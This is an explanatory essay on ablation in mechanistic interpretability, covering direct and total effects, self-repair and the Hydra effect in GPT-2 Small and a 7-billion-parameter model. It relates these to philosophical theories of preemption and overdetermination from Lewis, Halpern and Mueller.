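# Preemption and the Hydra effect: components that matter only after another is removed

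## What it means to remove a component of a language model

Ablation is a standard way to find out what a part of a neural network does. While the network runs, a researcher replaces the part's output with a value that does not carry its normal information, then measures how much the network's answer changes. Ablation is one of the main methods of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do through their internal computations. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists attribution and the evaluation of unlearning (deleting knowledge from a trained model) among the kinds of work that depend on it. If the answer barely changes, researchers usually infer that the part was not doing much.

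An experiment on GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, shows how that inference can fail. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The right answer is "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences. Three small units called attention heads seemed to supply the name. They drew most of their input from the position of "Mary", and their output directly raised the score of "Mary". When the researchers simulated each head attending to a single name, that name was among the five top-scoring words in over 95 percent of trials, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. Yet when they removed all three of these "name mover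 heads" at once, the gap between the scores of the two names shrank by only 5 percent.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that removing the three heads moved the gap by only 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11 percent. The two experiments start from different baselines, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. The heads visibly promote the right answer, yet removing them has little effect. Explaining this requires two separate measures of a component's importance, both of which depend on how the model is built.

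### From a prompt to a score

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers often subtract the average logit from each one to measure changes in a token's logit relative to the others.

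Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention layer contains several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns weights to the current position and earlier ones, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result at the current position. The MLP block processes each position separately, through many neurons. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

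*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the description of the transformer that most later work on ablation uses. The residual stream is a running sum of vectors that starts with the original embedding. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. The output of an attention layer is itself the sum of its heads' outputs, so a researcher can split it into one vector per head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extends the split to single neurons. Here, "component" means any part whose output an experimenter can replace, whether a whole layer, a head, an MLP block or a neuron.

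The final step turns the sum into logits. The model first normalises the residual stream at the last position, dividing it by a number $\sigma$ that measures its overall size. In the variant called RMSNorm, $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the vector's entries; in LayerNorm the model subtracts the mean of the entries first and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Write $r$ for the final residual stream, $c_i$ for the output of component $i$ at the last position, and $w$ for the correct token's direction, with the fixed weights of the normalisation folded in. Leaving out a constant, which cancels in every comparison below, the correct token's logit is

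$$\text{logit} = \frac{w \cdot r}{\sigma} = \sum_i \frac{w \cdot c_i}{\sigma}.$$

So the logit is a sum of contributions, one from each component, provided the list doesn't include any output twice (for example, by including both a layer and its heads). But $\sigma$ depends on the whole stream, so changing one component's output slightly rescales the contributions of all the others.

### What to put in the gap

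An experimenter who removes a component from a transformer has to choose what replaces its output, because later layers will still compute with whatever they receive. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some reference set of inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different input.

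Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero, but there is no reason to think that zero is a neutral value for a component whose output is never near it. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may depend on the average output as a sort of built-in constant, and they found zero ablation noisy in practice. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) considers the method generally unprincipled, except for units whose default value is zero.

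A subtler problem with the mean is that it keeps whatever the reference inputs have in common. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the duplication signal that the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removed that signal while keeping the grammatical information.

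Resampling has the advantage of replacing the component's output with one it actually produces on some text. But a single draw is noisy, and if the other prompt calls for the same answer, the replacement will still support that answer. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 alternative prompts and averaged across them. Other options include replacing the output with the constant that minimises the model's loss, the subject of *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024).

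How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the experiment. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports a test of components that the researchers had identified as necessary for a given prediction. When they removed those components, the results under zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points. When they kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and in 3 percent with resampled values. An ablation result is hard to interpret if the replacement value isn't reported, especially when the ablation is large.

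### Direct effect and total effect

Ablating a head removes its own contribution to the correct token's logit. It also changes the residual stream that later components receive, which may change their contributions. Two measures separate these effects. This report counts both as losses, so a positive number means the ablation hurts the correct answer.

A component's direct effect is how much the correct token's logit falls when the component is ablated and all other components' outputs are held at their values from a run with nothing ablated. Its total effect is how much the logit falls when the outputs of all later components can change in response. An ordinary ablation experiment measures the total effect.

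The direct effect is easy to obtain because of the additive structure. Hold $\sigma$ at its intact value and let $\tilde{c}_k$ be the replacement for the output of component $k$. Every other term in the sum stays put, and the loss is

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{w \cdot (c_k - \tilde{c}_k)}{\sigma}.$$

Under zero ablation, $\tilde{c}_k$ is zero, which leaves only the component's intact output projected onto the correct token's direction. An experimenter can compute this projection for every component from one intact run. Researchers call it "direct logit attribution", or the "logit lens" when they apply it across the vocabulary. Under mean or resample ablation, the projection of $c_k$ alone leaves out the replacement's contribution, which McGrath and colleagues regard as negligible when the alternative prompts are well chosen. Only outputs at the last position can have a direct effect,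 because anything computed at an earlier position must pass through an attention head to reach the answer.

Holding $\sigma$ fixed is a convention that makes the projection less accurate. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the projection with a direct effect, measured by subtracting a head's output from the final residual stream and letting the model recompute the normalisation. Across the heads of GPT-2 Small, the two differed by 49 percent of the average effect size (confidence interval 30 to 66 percent). In a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to work without normalisation, the discrepancy was zero. An appendix to *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) reports that, for a few important neurons, projection and direct intervention agreed except in magnitude. The projection is probably a better guide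 to which components push towards an answer than to the exact size of their effects.

With the normalisation fixed, the relation between the two effects takes only a few lines. Let $d_i = w \cdot c_i / \sigma$ be the contribution of component $i$ in the intact run and $d_i'$ its contribution in the run where component $k$ is ablated. The total effect is the whole loss:

$$\text{total effect} = \sum_i (d_i - d_i').$$

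Components that come before $k$, or alongside it in the same layer, never receive its output. Their contributions do not change and their terms are zero. The term for $k$ itself is the direct effect. The remaining terms belong to downstream components, and for each of these $d_j' - d_j$ is the amount by which its contribution to the correct token rises after the ablation. Hence

$$\text{total effect} = \text{direct effect} - \sum_{j\ \text{downstream}} (d_j' - d_j).$$

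In words, the total effect is the direct effect minus whatever help the downstream components add, where a downstream change that hurts the correct token counts as negative help. Take an invented case in which head A has a direct effect of 2.0 logits:

| Component | Contribution, intact run | Contribution, A ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Later head B | 0.1 | 1.0 | +0.9 |
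| Later MLP block M | −0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Correct token's logit | 6.3 | 5.7 | −0.6 |

Downstream components offset 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 of the direct effect, so the total effect is 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6. Someone who saw only the ablation result would credit head A with less than a third of what it contributes in the intact run. Self-repair is any downstream response that makes the total effect of an ablation smaller than its direct effect. Here B starts to support the answer, while M only opposes it less, a difference that isn't visible in the sum but becomes important later.

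If the model recomputes its normalisation after the ablation, as it does in an ordinary run, the identity needs another term for the change in $\sigma$. Rushing and Nanda keep this term separate from the changes in heads and MLP blocks because rescaling can itself produce self-repair.

Papers differ in their sign conventions and terminology. Rushing and Nanda, like McGrath and colleagues, subtract the intact logit from the ablated one, so damage is negative. Mueller calls the change in output after an intervention the "indirect effect", whereas McGrath and colleagues use that term only for the part of the effect that passes through other components.

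In the experiment that gave the Hydra effect its name, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect in most layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. They had expected it to be larger, because components in a trained network depend on one another. In the IOI task, for example, Wang and colleagues found four heads that influence the answer by steering the name movers' attention away from "John", and spoiling that signal significantly reduced the gap between the names. Removing a component should therefore take away its own contribution and also impair the components that depend on it, which would make the help in the identity negative.

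### Circuits

Researchers usually remove components to find a circuit, a set of components and connections claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and define a circuit as the subgraph responsible for the behaviour. Their circuit for IOI has 26 heads. To test it, they mean-ablated all the heads outside it but left the MLP blocks alone. The gap between the two names was then 87 percent of the full model's.

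Researchers therefore use ablation twice, first to decide which components belong in the circuit and then to check that those components suffice. Self-repair can interfere with both steps. If the rest of the model compensates for the loss of a component, that component may never be included in the circuit. Gong and colleagues argue that a circuit may also explain the intact model correctly and still be incomplete once an experimenter ablates part of it, because components that previously played little or no role begin to matter.

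## Preemption: why removing a cause can leave the effect in place

Removing a component and checking whether the answer changes applies a much older test for causes. The philosopher David Lewis gave the test its best-known form in 1973. He thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, 2001). He spelled out the difference with a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. When two separate events, c and e, both occurred, e causally depends on c if e would not have occurred without c.

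The test needs a rule for imagining the absence of c. Lewis's rule is to keep the past as it was until just before c, remove c by a small local "miracle", and let the ordinary laws operate from then on. Ablation follows this rule closely, with the overridden output as the miracle and the network's unchanged weights as the laws. An interpretability researcher can run the network again to see what happens without c, which philosophers can only argue about.

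Lewis held that causal dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. One event can cause another that would have happened anyway, and the cases that show this have the same structure as the name mover experiment.

### Suzy, Billy and the two assassins

The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's rock flies through the place where the bottle stood a moment earlier. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter. But if she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so the shattering doesn't causally depend on her throw. It doesn't depend on Billy's throw either, so we can't identify a cause by applying the counterfactual test to one throw at a time.

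This is preemption, in which one cause produces an effect and keeps a second from acting, though the second would have produced the effect alone. Lewis distinguished two kinds by when the backup process stops. The rock story is a case of late preemption, because Billy's throw fails only when Suzy's has produced the effect. In early preemption, something cuts off the backup process before the main process has finished. In Lewis's example, two assassins aim at a dictator. Assassin A pulls her trigger, and assassin B sees this and holds his fire. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) turns the rock story into a case of early preemption by having Billy wait with his rock and throw only if Suzy doesn't.

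In overdetermination, unlike preemption, two causes act at once and neither holds the other back. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw independently, both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, and either would have broken it. Lewis thought people's judgements about such cases were too unclear to be a fair test of a theory. But removing one throw at a time gives the same result as in preemption, because the bottle still breaks each time and the test identifies neither throw as a cause.

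Lewis could handle the case of the assassins by looking at intermediate steps. The bullet's flight depends on A taking aim. Once the bullet is in the air, B has already held his fire, so the death depends on the bullet. Lewis therefore counted c as a cause of e whenever a chain of such dependences links them, and no chain runs from B's taking aim to the death. This doesn't work for late preemption. Billy's rock is also in the air while Suzy's is in flight, so the shattering never depends on hers.

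Early preemption is the closer match to what can happen in a transformer. The model produces its logits once, after every layer has run, so one component can't produce the answer before another has finished running. But an earlier component can change the residual stream that a later one reads, and the later one may then contribute less, much as assassin B holds back. A component can therefore preempt only components downstream of it.

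Whether the shattering depended on Suzy's throw depends on how finely we define the effect. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle slightly later, and if that counts as a different shattering, the actual one did depend on Suzy. Lewis rejected defining events this finely as a general policy because it produces far too many causes. If a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner would count as a cause of his death. Ablation experiments involve a similar choice. Nearly every component in the network is a cause of a logit's exact value, but few are causes of the model's top-ranked answer, and compensation can hide those much more easily.

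### A model with two components

The structure is easier to see with 0/1 values. Let $A_1$ be the primary component, $A_2$ the backup and $B$ the behaviour, where 1 means "active" or "present":

$$A_1 = 1, \qquad A_2 = 1 - A_1, \qquad B = \max(A_1, A_2).$$

The backup is active only if the primary is not, and the behaviour occurs if either is active. Removing a component means setting its variable to 0, whatever its equation would have given.

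| Removed | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $A_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $A_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither removal alone changes $B$. Removing both does.

Replacing the second equation with $A_2 = 1$ turns this into a model of overdetermination, in which both components are active from the start. The column for $B$ is still 1, 1, 1, 0, and only the column for $A_2$ changes, to 1, 1, 0, 0. An experimenter who recorded only the behaviour could therefore run every ablation and still not know which of the two structures the network has.

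Walkingshaw and Erwig (2011), in *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation*, illustrate the same point with a private who charges when a superior officer orders him to. In one model, an order from either the general or the major is enough, while in a second, an order from the general cancels any order from the major. The private does the same thing in both models under all four combinations of orders. But when both officers order a charge, either order counts as a cause in the first model, and only the general's does in the second. The models differ in an intermediate variable, the major's *effective* order. In a network, the corresponding evidence is the backup component's own contribution in the intact run, which ablating the primary component doesn't reveal.

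### Halpern's definition

A good definition of causation should pick out $A_1$ in the first model and treat the second differently. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers one that does. It revises two earlier definitions that Halpern, a computer scientist, had developed with Judea Pearl. All of them describe a situation by variables and equations, as above. Under the modified definition, the fact that $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

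1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in the actual situation.
2. There is some set $W$ of other variables such that, if we hold $W$ at its actual values and change $X$ to some other value $x'$, $\varphi$ is no longer true.
3. $X$ is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

$X$ may be one variable or several, and $W$ may be empty. When $W$ is empty and $X$ is a single variable, the second condition is the counterfactual test, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. Anything that passes that test therefore still counts as a cause. The new definition also lets us hold part of the situation fixed as it actually was.

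In the preemption model, let $X$ be $A_1$ and $W$ be $A_2$. If we hold $A_2$ at its actual value of 0 and set $A_1$ to 0, then $B = \max(0, 0) = 0$, so $A_1 = 1$ is a cause of $B = 1$. $A_2 = 0$ is not a cause, because changing $A_2$ to 1 leaves $B$ at 1 whatever else we hold fixed. The pair $A_1 = 1$ and $A_2 = 0$ fails the minimality condition because $A_1 = 1$ is a cause on its own.

With overdetermination, the actual value of $A_2$ is 1. If we hold it there and remove $A_1$, $B$ stays at 1, and the same happens if we hold $A_1$ and remove $A_2$. $B$ changes only if both variables change, so the pair is the cause and each component is only part of it. Halpern's example is a forest fire started by a lightning strike and a dropped match, either of which would have been enough.

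Not everyone will like that verdict, and the two earlier definitions gave a different one. They allowed $W$ to take values it didn't actually have, so one could suppose there was no match and conclude that the lightning alone was a cause. They then needed an extra condition to stop the same reasoning from making Billy a cause of the shattering. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition, including the modified one, is the right one, and that the most one can show is that a definition is useful.

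Which events count as causes also depends on which variables the causal model includes. If the original rock story has only three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters), its equations are the same as those of the forest fire, and Suzy's throw counts as only part of a cause. Halpern has to add variables for whose rock hits the bottle. He can then hold "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value of 0, and the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. A similar problem arises when a researcher treats several consecutive layers of a network as one component. The causal model cannot represent preemption between parts of that block, because it has no variable for the part that stayed inactive.

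### The link to direct effects

Experimenters also define a direct effect by holding other variables at their actual values. This corresponds to Halpern's second condition with every other component in $W$. For a total effect, $W$ is empty, and the experiment is a plain counterfactual test. In the 0/1 preemption model, removing $A_1$ has a total effect of $1 - 1 = 0$ on $B$ and a direct effect of $1 - 0 = 1$, and the difference between the two is the amount of self-repair.

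Other work on actual causation describes the role of the frozen variables similarly. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that fixing the variables off a path at their actual values isolates the causation along that path. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) applies Halpern's definition to a network's input features, though not to its internal components, and explains that variables held fixed "cannot mask or compensate for the change".

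The correspondence is imperfect because Halpern's definition allows any choice of $W$, while a direct effect uses one particular choice. If a component's direct effect is large enough to change the outcome, the component meets Halpern's second condition. But a component can be a cause without a direct effect. Suppose head S contributes nothing directly to the correct token's logit but steers the attention of a later head N, which does contribute directly. With nothing held fixed, ablating S disrupts N's contribution and makes the answer worse, so S is a cause.

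If the model also has a backup head K that makes up for N's failure, the direct effect of S is still zero, and its total effect is zero as well. To show that S matters, an experimenter would have to freeze K and let N respond. Finding the right set to freeze can take a great deal of computation. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, note that an exact search has to consider exponentially many candidate sets, and they replace it with random sampling. For a head in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the 132 heads in later layers give $2^{132}$ possible sets to freeze, more than $10^{39}$, even without counting neurons.

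Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, also raises a problem about doses for Halpern's definition. He imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. Had Julie given nothing, Bob would have lived, so under Halpern's definition her dose is a cause by itself and Jane's isn't part of one. But if Julie could only have given a half dose or a whole one, cutting hers to a half wouldn't have saved Bob, because the two halves together are lethal. He would have lived only if both women had given less, so Jane's dose is now part of a cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that whether Jane's dose is part of a cause shouldn't depend on which alternatives were open to Julie.

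In an ablation experiment, the replacement value corresponds to Julie's alternatives. Zero ablation is like Julie giving nothing. Mean ablation may leave some of the component's usual support in place, which is closer to her giving a half dose. Whether a second component turns out to produce the behaviour jointly with the first may therefore depend on the replacement value the experimenter chooses.

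### Mueller's argument about interpretability

Mueller brought these problems to interpretability in 2024. He argues that the field takes the counterfactual theory of causation for granted, since researchers who call a method causal usually mean that it changes an input or an activation and measures the effect on the output. They therefore inherit the theory's known failures, and he expects that, as a result, ablating components one at a time will tend to miss causes that have a substitute.

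Simultaneous redundant causes are rare in everyday life, but Mueller sees reasons to expect many of them in neural networks. All the neurons in an MLP block act at once, and some probably have similar effects on later components. Researchers can also prune models, or train smaller models to imitate them, without much loss in performance, which suggests substantial duplication. He describes two neurons that can each push a third close to the top of its range, so that both together have little more effect than either alone. Ablating just one barely changes the third neuron, and a researcher who tested neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

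Mueller classes the Hydra effect, and the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found, as preemption. He concedes that there was evidence that redundancy is common and overdetermination is possible, but nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, meaning a group of active components any one of which could be removed without effect. He suggests that when several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference.

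The additive structure of the logit supports him. If we replace the maximum in the 0/1 model with a sum, $B = A_1 + A_2$, the preemption model gives the same value of $B$ in all four rows, because the two components are never active together. In the overdetermination model, the sum is 2 in the intact run and 1 after either removal, so a single ablation would detect the loss. Overdetermination stays hidden only if something limits the benefit of having both components, such as a neuron near the top of its range, as in Mueller's example, a probability already close to 1, or a yes-or-no measure like whether the right token ranks first. Preemption needs no such limit, which may partly explain why examples of it were found first.

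Mueller's other concern is that counterfactual dependence isn't always transitive. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Her survival depends on her ducking, and her ducking depends on the boulder, but her survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Similarly, ablating one component may leave the output almost unchanged, even though that component strongly affects a second one that strongly affects the output. Mueller therefore advises researchers to read each connection in a circuit as a claim about only the two components it connects, unless all of the first component's influence has to pass through the second.

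### What single ablations would find

According to Mueller, a search using simple ablations would discover $A_1$ in a case of preemption but would not discover $A_2$ unless the experimenter had ablated $A_1$ first. He is right about $A_2$, because ablating a component that contributes nothing in the intact run changes nothing. But his claim about $A_1$ conflicts with the 0/1 model, in which removing $A_1$ leaves $B$ at 1. It also conflicts with his own account of the rocks, in which preventing Suzy's throw would not prevent the shattering. If the backup compensates completely, single ablations miss both components.

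His claim does hold when compensation is partial. Let $d$ be the direct effect of $A_1$, and let $r$ be the fraction of it that $A_2$ makes up after the ablation. Then

$$\text{total effect of } A_1 = d\,(1 - r).$$

Researchers generally keep a component only if its effect exceeds a threshold, so whether they find $A_1$ depends on $r$ and the threshold. The table below uses invented numbers, with $d = 2.0$ logits and a backup that is completely inactive in the intact run.

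| Fraction made up ($r$) | Loss from removing $A_1$ | Loss from removing $A_2$ | Further loss from removing $A_2$ after $A_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

With a threshold of 0.5 logits, a researcher would find $A_1$ in the first two rows and nothing in the last two. As the backup becomes more effective, it is easier to detect once $A_1$ is gone (final column), but a researcher who relies on single ablations has less reason to ablate $A_1$ first.

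The name movers in GPT-2 Small are close to the bottom of this table. A researcher who removed the three as a group, and kept them in the circuit only if the gap between the names shrank by at least 10 percent, would exclude them based on Wang and colleagues' figure of 5 percent but include them based on Gong and colleagues' 11 percent. Preemption hides the backup, as Mueller says, but it can also hide the component that normally produces the effect. Researchers who rely on ablation alone would then have no sign that anything was missing. Later sections cover the procedures that avoid this, including those Mueller proposes.

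### When a component counts as preempted

Mueller describes preemption as a case where a backup component could produce the behaviour on its own, but the primary component keeps it from acting.

The sensible reading of "on its own" is that the backup's contribution keeps the output close to the original when the primary component is ablated and everything else still runs. The rest of the network has to keep running because no attention head could complete a sentence without it. Sufficiency is therefore a matter of degree, and it may belong to a group. If three later heads each make up for a third of the lost effect, they are sufficient only together.

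To count as preempted, a component must contribute little in the intact run and more once the primary component's signal is gone. An overdetermining cause fails this condition because it is already active. So does a counterweight, a component that opposes the primary one in the intact run and opposes it less after the ablation. The MLP block in the earlier invented example reduced the damage from head A's ablation, but it was active all along and never supported the answer, so it isn't a preempted cause. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether the components that compensate in real models are more like assassin B or this MLP block.

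Dyrkolbotn proposes a "principle of presumption" for such cases, under which we should treat a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that something blocked it. A small ablation effect is not such evidence, because ablating a component that never does anything also has little effect. To show that a component was preempted, an experimenter has to measure its contribution both with and without the primary component.

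## How the Hydra effect was measured

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind came to the Hydra effect while trying to automate ablation. They wanted an algorithm to remove a model's components one after another, which led them to study how the rest of the computation changes after each removal. They measured the direct and total effect of every layer in one model, and recorded what every other layer contributed before and after each ablation. Anyone with access to a model's internal activations can repeat the experiment.

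### The model and the prompts

The model has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. It follows the recipe of DeepMind's Chinchilla models, with a smaller training set to suit its size. DeepMind trained it without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Earlier work on GPT-2 had suggested dropout as the reason for backup behaviour.

The prompts come from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements designed to test methods for editing what a model knows. Each entry has a subject, a relation, the true answer and a false one. McGrath and colleagues kept only the subject and the relation, which gives prompts like "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". They chose 1,209 prompts that the model could complete correctly. Known-Facts, the file of true statements from which Ahmad and colleagues built their prompts, also has 1,209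 records. The matching count doesn't prove that the two sets are the same, but Known-Facts is public and a sensible starting point for anyone repeating the experiment.

For each prompt, the measure is the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token minus the average logit. That token is normally the correct answer, because the model has learned these facts. The same definitions of direct and total effect apply.

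### The procedure step by step

1. Run the model on a prompt with nothing ablated. Save the output of every attention layer and MLP block at the last position, along with the normalisation factor $\sigma$.
2. Project each output onto the top-ranked token's direction and divide by $\sigma$. This gives every layer's contribution $d_l$ in the intact run.
3. Pick an attention layer $k$. Replace its output at the last position with the output it produced on a different prompt from the dataset, and let all later layers respond.
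4. Project the outputs again to get the contributions $d_l'$ in the ablated run. Record the final logit as well, which gives the total effect.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 15 different replacement prompts and average the results.
6. Do the same for every other attention layer and MLP block, and for every prompt.

With 64 layers and blocks, 15 replacements and 1,209 prompts, this comes to about 1.16 million ablated runs.

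Two details are easy to get wrong: the normalisation factor in step 4 and the position of the ablation. McGrath and colleagues state that layers upstream of the ablation have exactly the same contributions in both runs. This holds only if the experimenter divides by the intact run's $\sigma$ both times, because the ablation usually changes $\sigma$ and would otherwise rescale every layer's contribution. They ablated the layer only at the last position, so any information about Honus Wagner that the model computed at the position of his name is still there, and a later attention layer can still retrieve it. Ablating the layer at every position would also remove some of the information a backup needs, and might well show less compensation.

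To measure the response as a whole, McGrath and colleagues add up the changes in all downstream contributions and call the sum the compensatory effect. For an ablation of attention layer $k$ it is

$$\text{CE}_k = \sum_{\substack{\text{attention layers}\\ l > k}} (d_l' - d_l) \;+\; \sum_{\substack{\text{MLP blocks}\\ l \ge k}} (d_l' - d_l).$$

The MLP sum starts at $k$ because the MLP block in layer $k$ receives the output of that layer's attention layer. If the experimenter ablates the MLP block instead, both sums start at $k + 1$. Both sums must also start at $k + 1$ in models such as Pythia-1B, where the attention layer and MLP block of the same layer run in parallel.

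This is the downstream sum in the identity linking direct and total effects. It was 1.4 logits in the earlier example with head A.

### What the ablations showed

Direct and total effects correlated poorly except in the late layers. Compensation explains little of this mismatch in the early layers. Early attention layers have large total effects and almost no direct effect because they supply information that later layers turn into an answer. In the late layers, the two measures have to agree because few layers remain that could respond. Compensation appears in the middle of the network, where layers have sizeable direct effects but removing one changes the output much less than its direct effect predicts. A low correlation across the whole network is therefore weak evidence of self-repair, and the compensatory effect is more informative.

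Before analysing the whole dataset, McGrath and colleagues looked at single prompts on which one attention layer had a large direct effect. When they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the answer than in the intact run, while the other attention layers barely changed. They named this growth in a later attention layer the Hydra effect. Many MLP blocks had been pushing the answer's logit down in the intact run, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and these blocks pushed it down less after the ablation. They describe the evidence from these examples as largely anecdotal.

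For each attention layer, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the direct effect to the compensatory effect across the full dataset of 1,209 prompts. The slope estimates the fraction of the lost logit value that downstream layers restore. It was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation was incomplete on average. In the middle layers, where the response was strongest, downstream changes restored about 70 percent of the loss.

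The line fit best at layer 23, where it explained 92 percent of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the downstream response is across prompts, not how much of the direct effect is restored. If the downstream layers restored exactly a tenth of the direct effect on every prompt, the line would explain 100 percent of the variance, but 90 percent of the damage would remain.

McGrath and colleagues split the compensatory effect into its attention and MLP parts and found that the balance shifts with depth. When they ablated earlier layers, changes in later attention layers played a considerably larger role. By layer 22, the MLP part predicted the response much better, and when they ablated layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLP blocks that suppressed the answer less. This fits the layout of the network, because attention layer 20, whose effect grew in the examples, comes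 before layer 23 and can't be affected by its removal.

The paper credits the 92 percent to the Hydra effect, although it also reports that attention layers hardly contributed at that depth. If "Hydra effect" means that a later attention layer takes over, this statistic, the best known in the paper, is instead evidence for what was earlier called a release of counterweights. The 92 percent is therefore the wrong number to cite as evidence that language models contain backup components. The layer 18 example and the attention part of the response at earlier layers support that claim better.

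### Two equations that hide a cause

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show that a takeover and a release can look identical from outside. Let $u$ be the input and let a component $x$ copy it, so that $x = u$ in the intact run. The output is

$$y = x + f(x, u),$$

where $f$ is the response of everything downstream. They ask which functions $f$ would make the total effect of setting $x$ to 0 vanish, and give two:

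$$f(x,u) = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad\qquad f(x,u) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u\\ u & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}.$$

The label "self-repair" is narrower here than elsewhere, since erasure also makes a total effect smaller than a direct effect. For any non-zero $u$, the values are:

| Case | $x$ | $f$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | $u$ | $-u$ | $0$ |
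| Erasure, $x$ ablated | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| Erasure, $x$ ablated and $f$ frozen | $0$ | $-u$ | $-u$ |
| Self-repair, intact | $u$ | $0$ | $u$ |
| Self-repair, $x$ ablated | $0$ | $u$ | $u$ |
| Self-repair, $x$ ablated and $f$ frozen | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

In both cases, the output doesn't change when $x$ goes to 0, so the total effect is zero, and the direct effect, measured with $f$ frozen at its intact value, is $u$. The compensatory effect is also $u$ in both, because $f$ rises from $-u$ to 0 under erasure and from 0 to $u$ under self-repair. Only the intact value of $f$ distinguishes the two mechanisms, so step 2 of the procedure has to keep the sign of each layer's contribution.

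The equations also differ in the inputs $f$ needs. Erasure depends only on $x$, so a component that reads $x$ and writes its negative is enough. Self-repair also depends on $u$, so the backup must be able to get the information that $x$ carried from another source. In the Counterfact experiment, that source could be the earlier positions, which were left untouched.

Compensation in real models is partial. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds some amount to a logit and a later component that reads this output and subtracts 70 percent of that amount. Removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 30 percent of what the direct effect predicts. This example reproduces the 70 percent figure even though no component has taken over the removed component's role.

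### Erasure in other models

More recent work suggests that layers cancel part of each other's output even when no component has been removed. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. They measured the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. When the researchers analysed attention and MLP outputs separately, most of the cancelling seemed to come from the MLP blocks.

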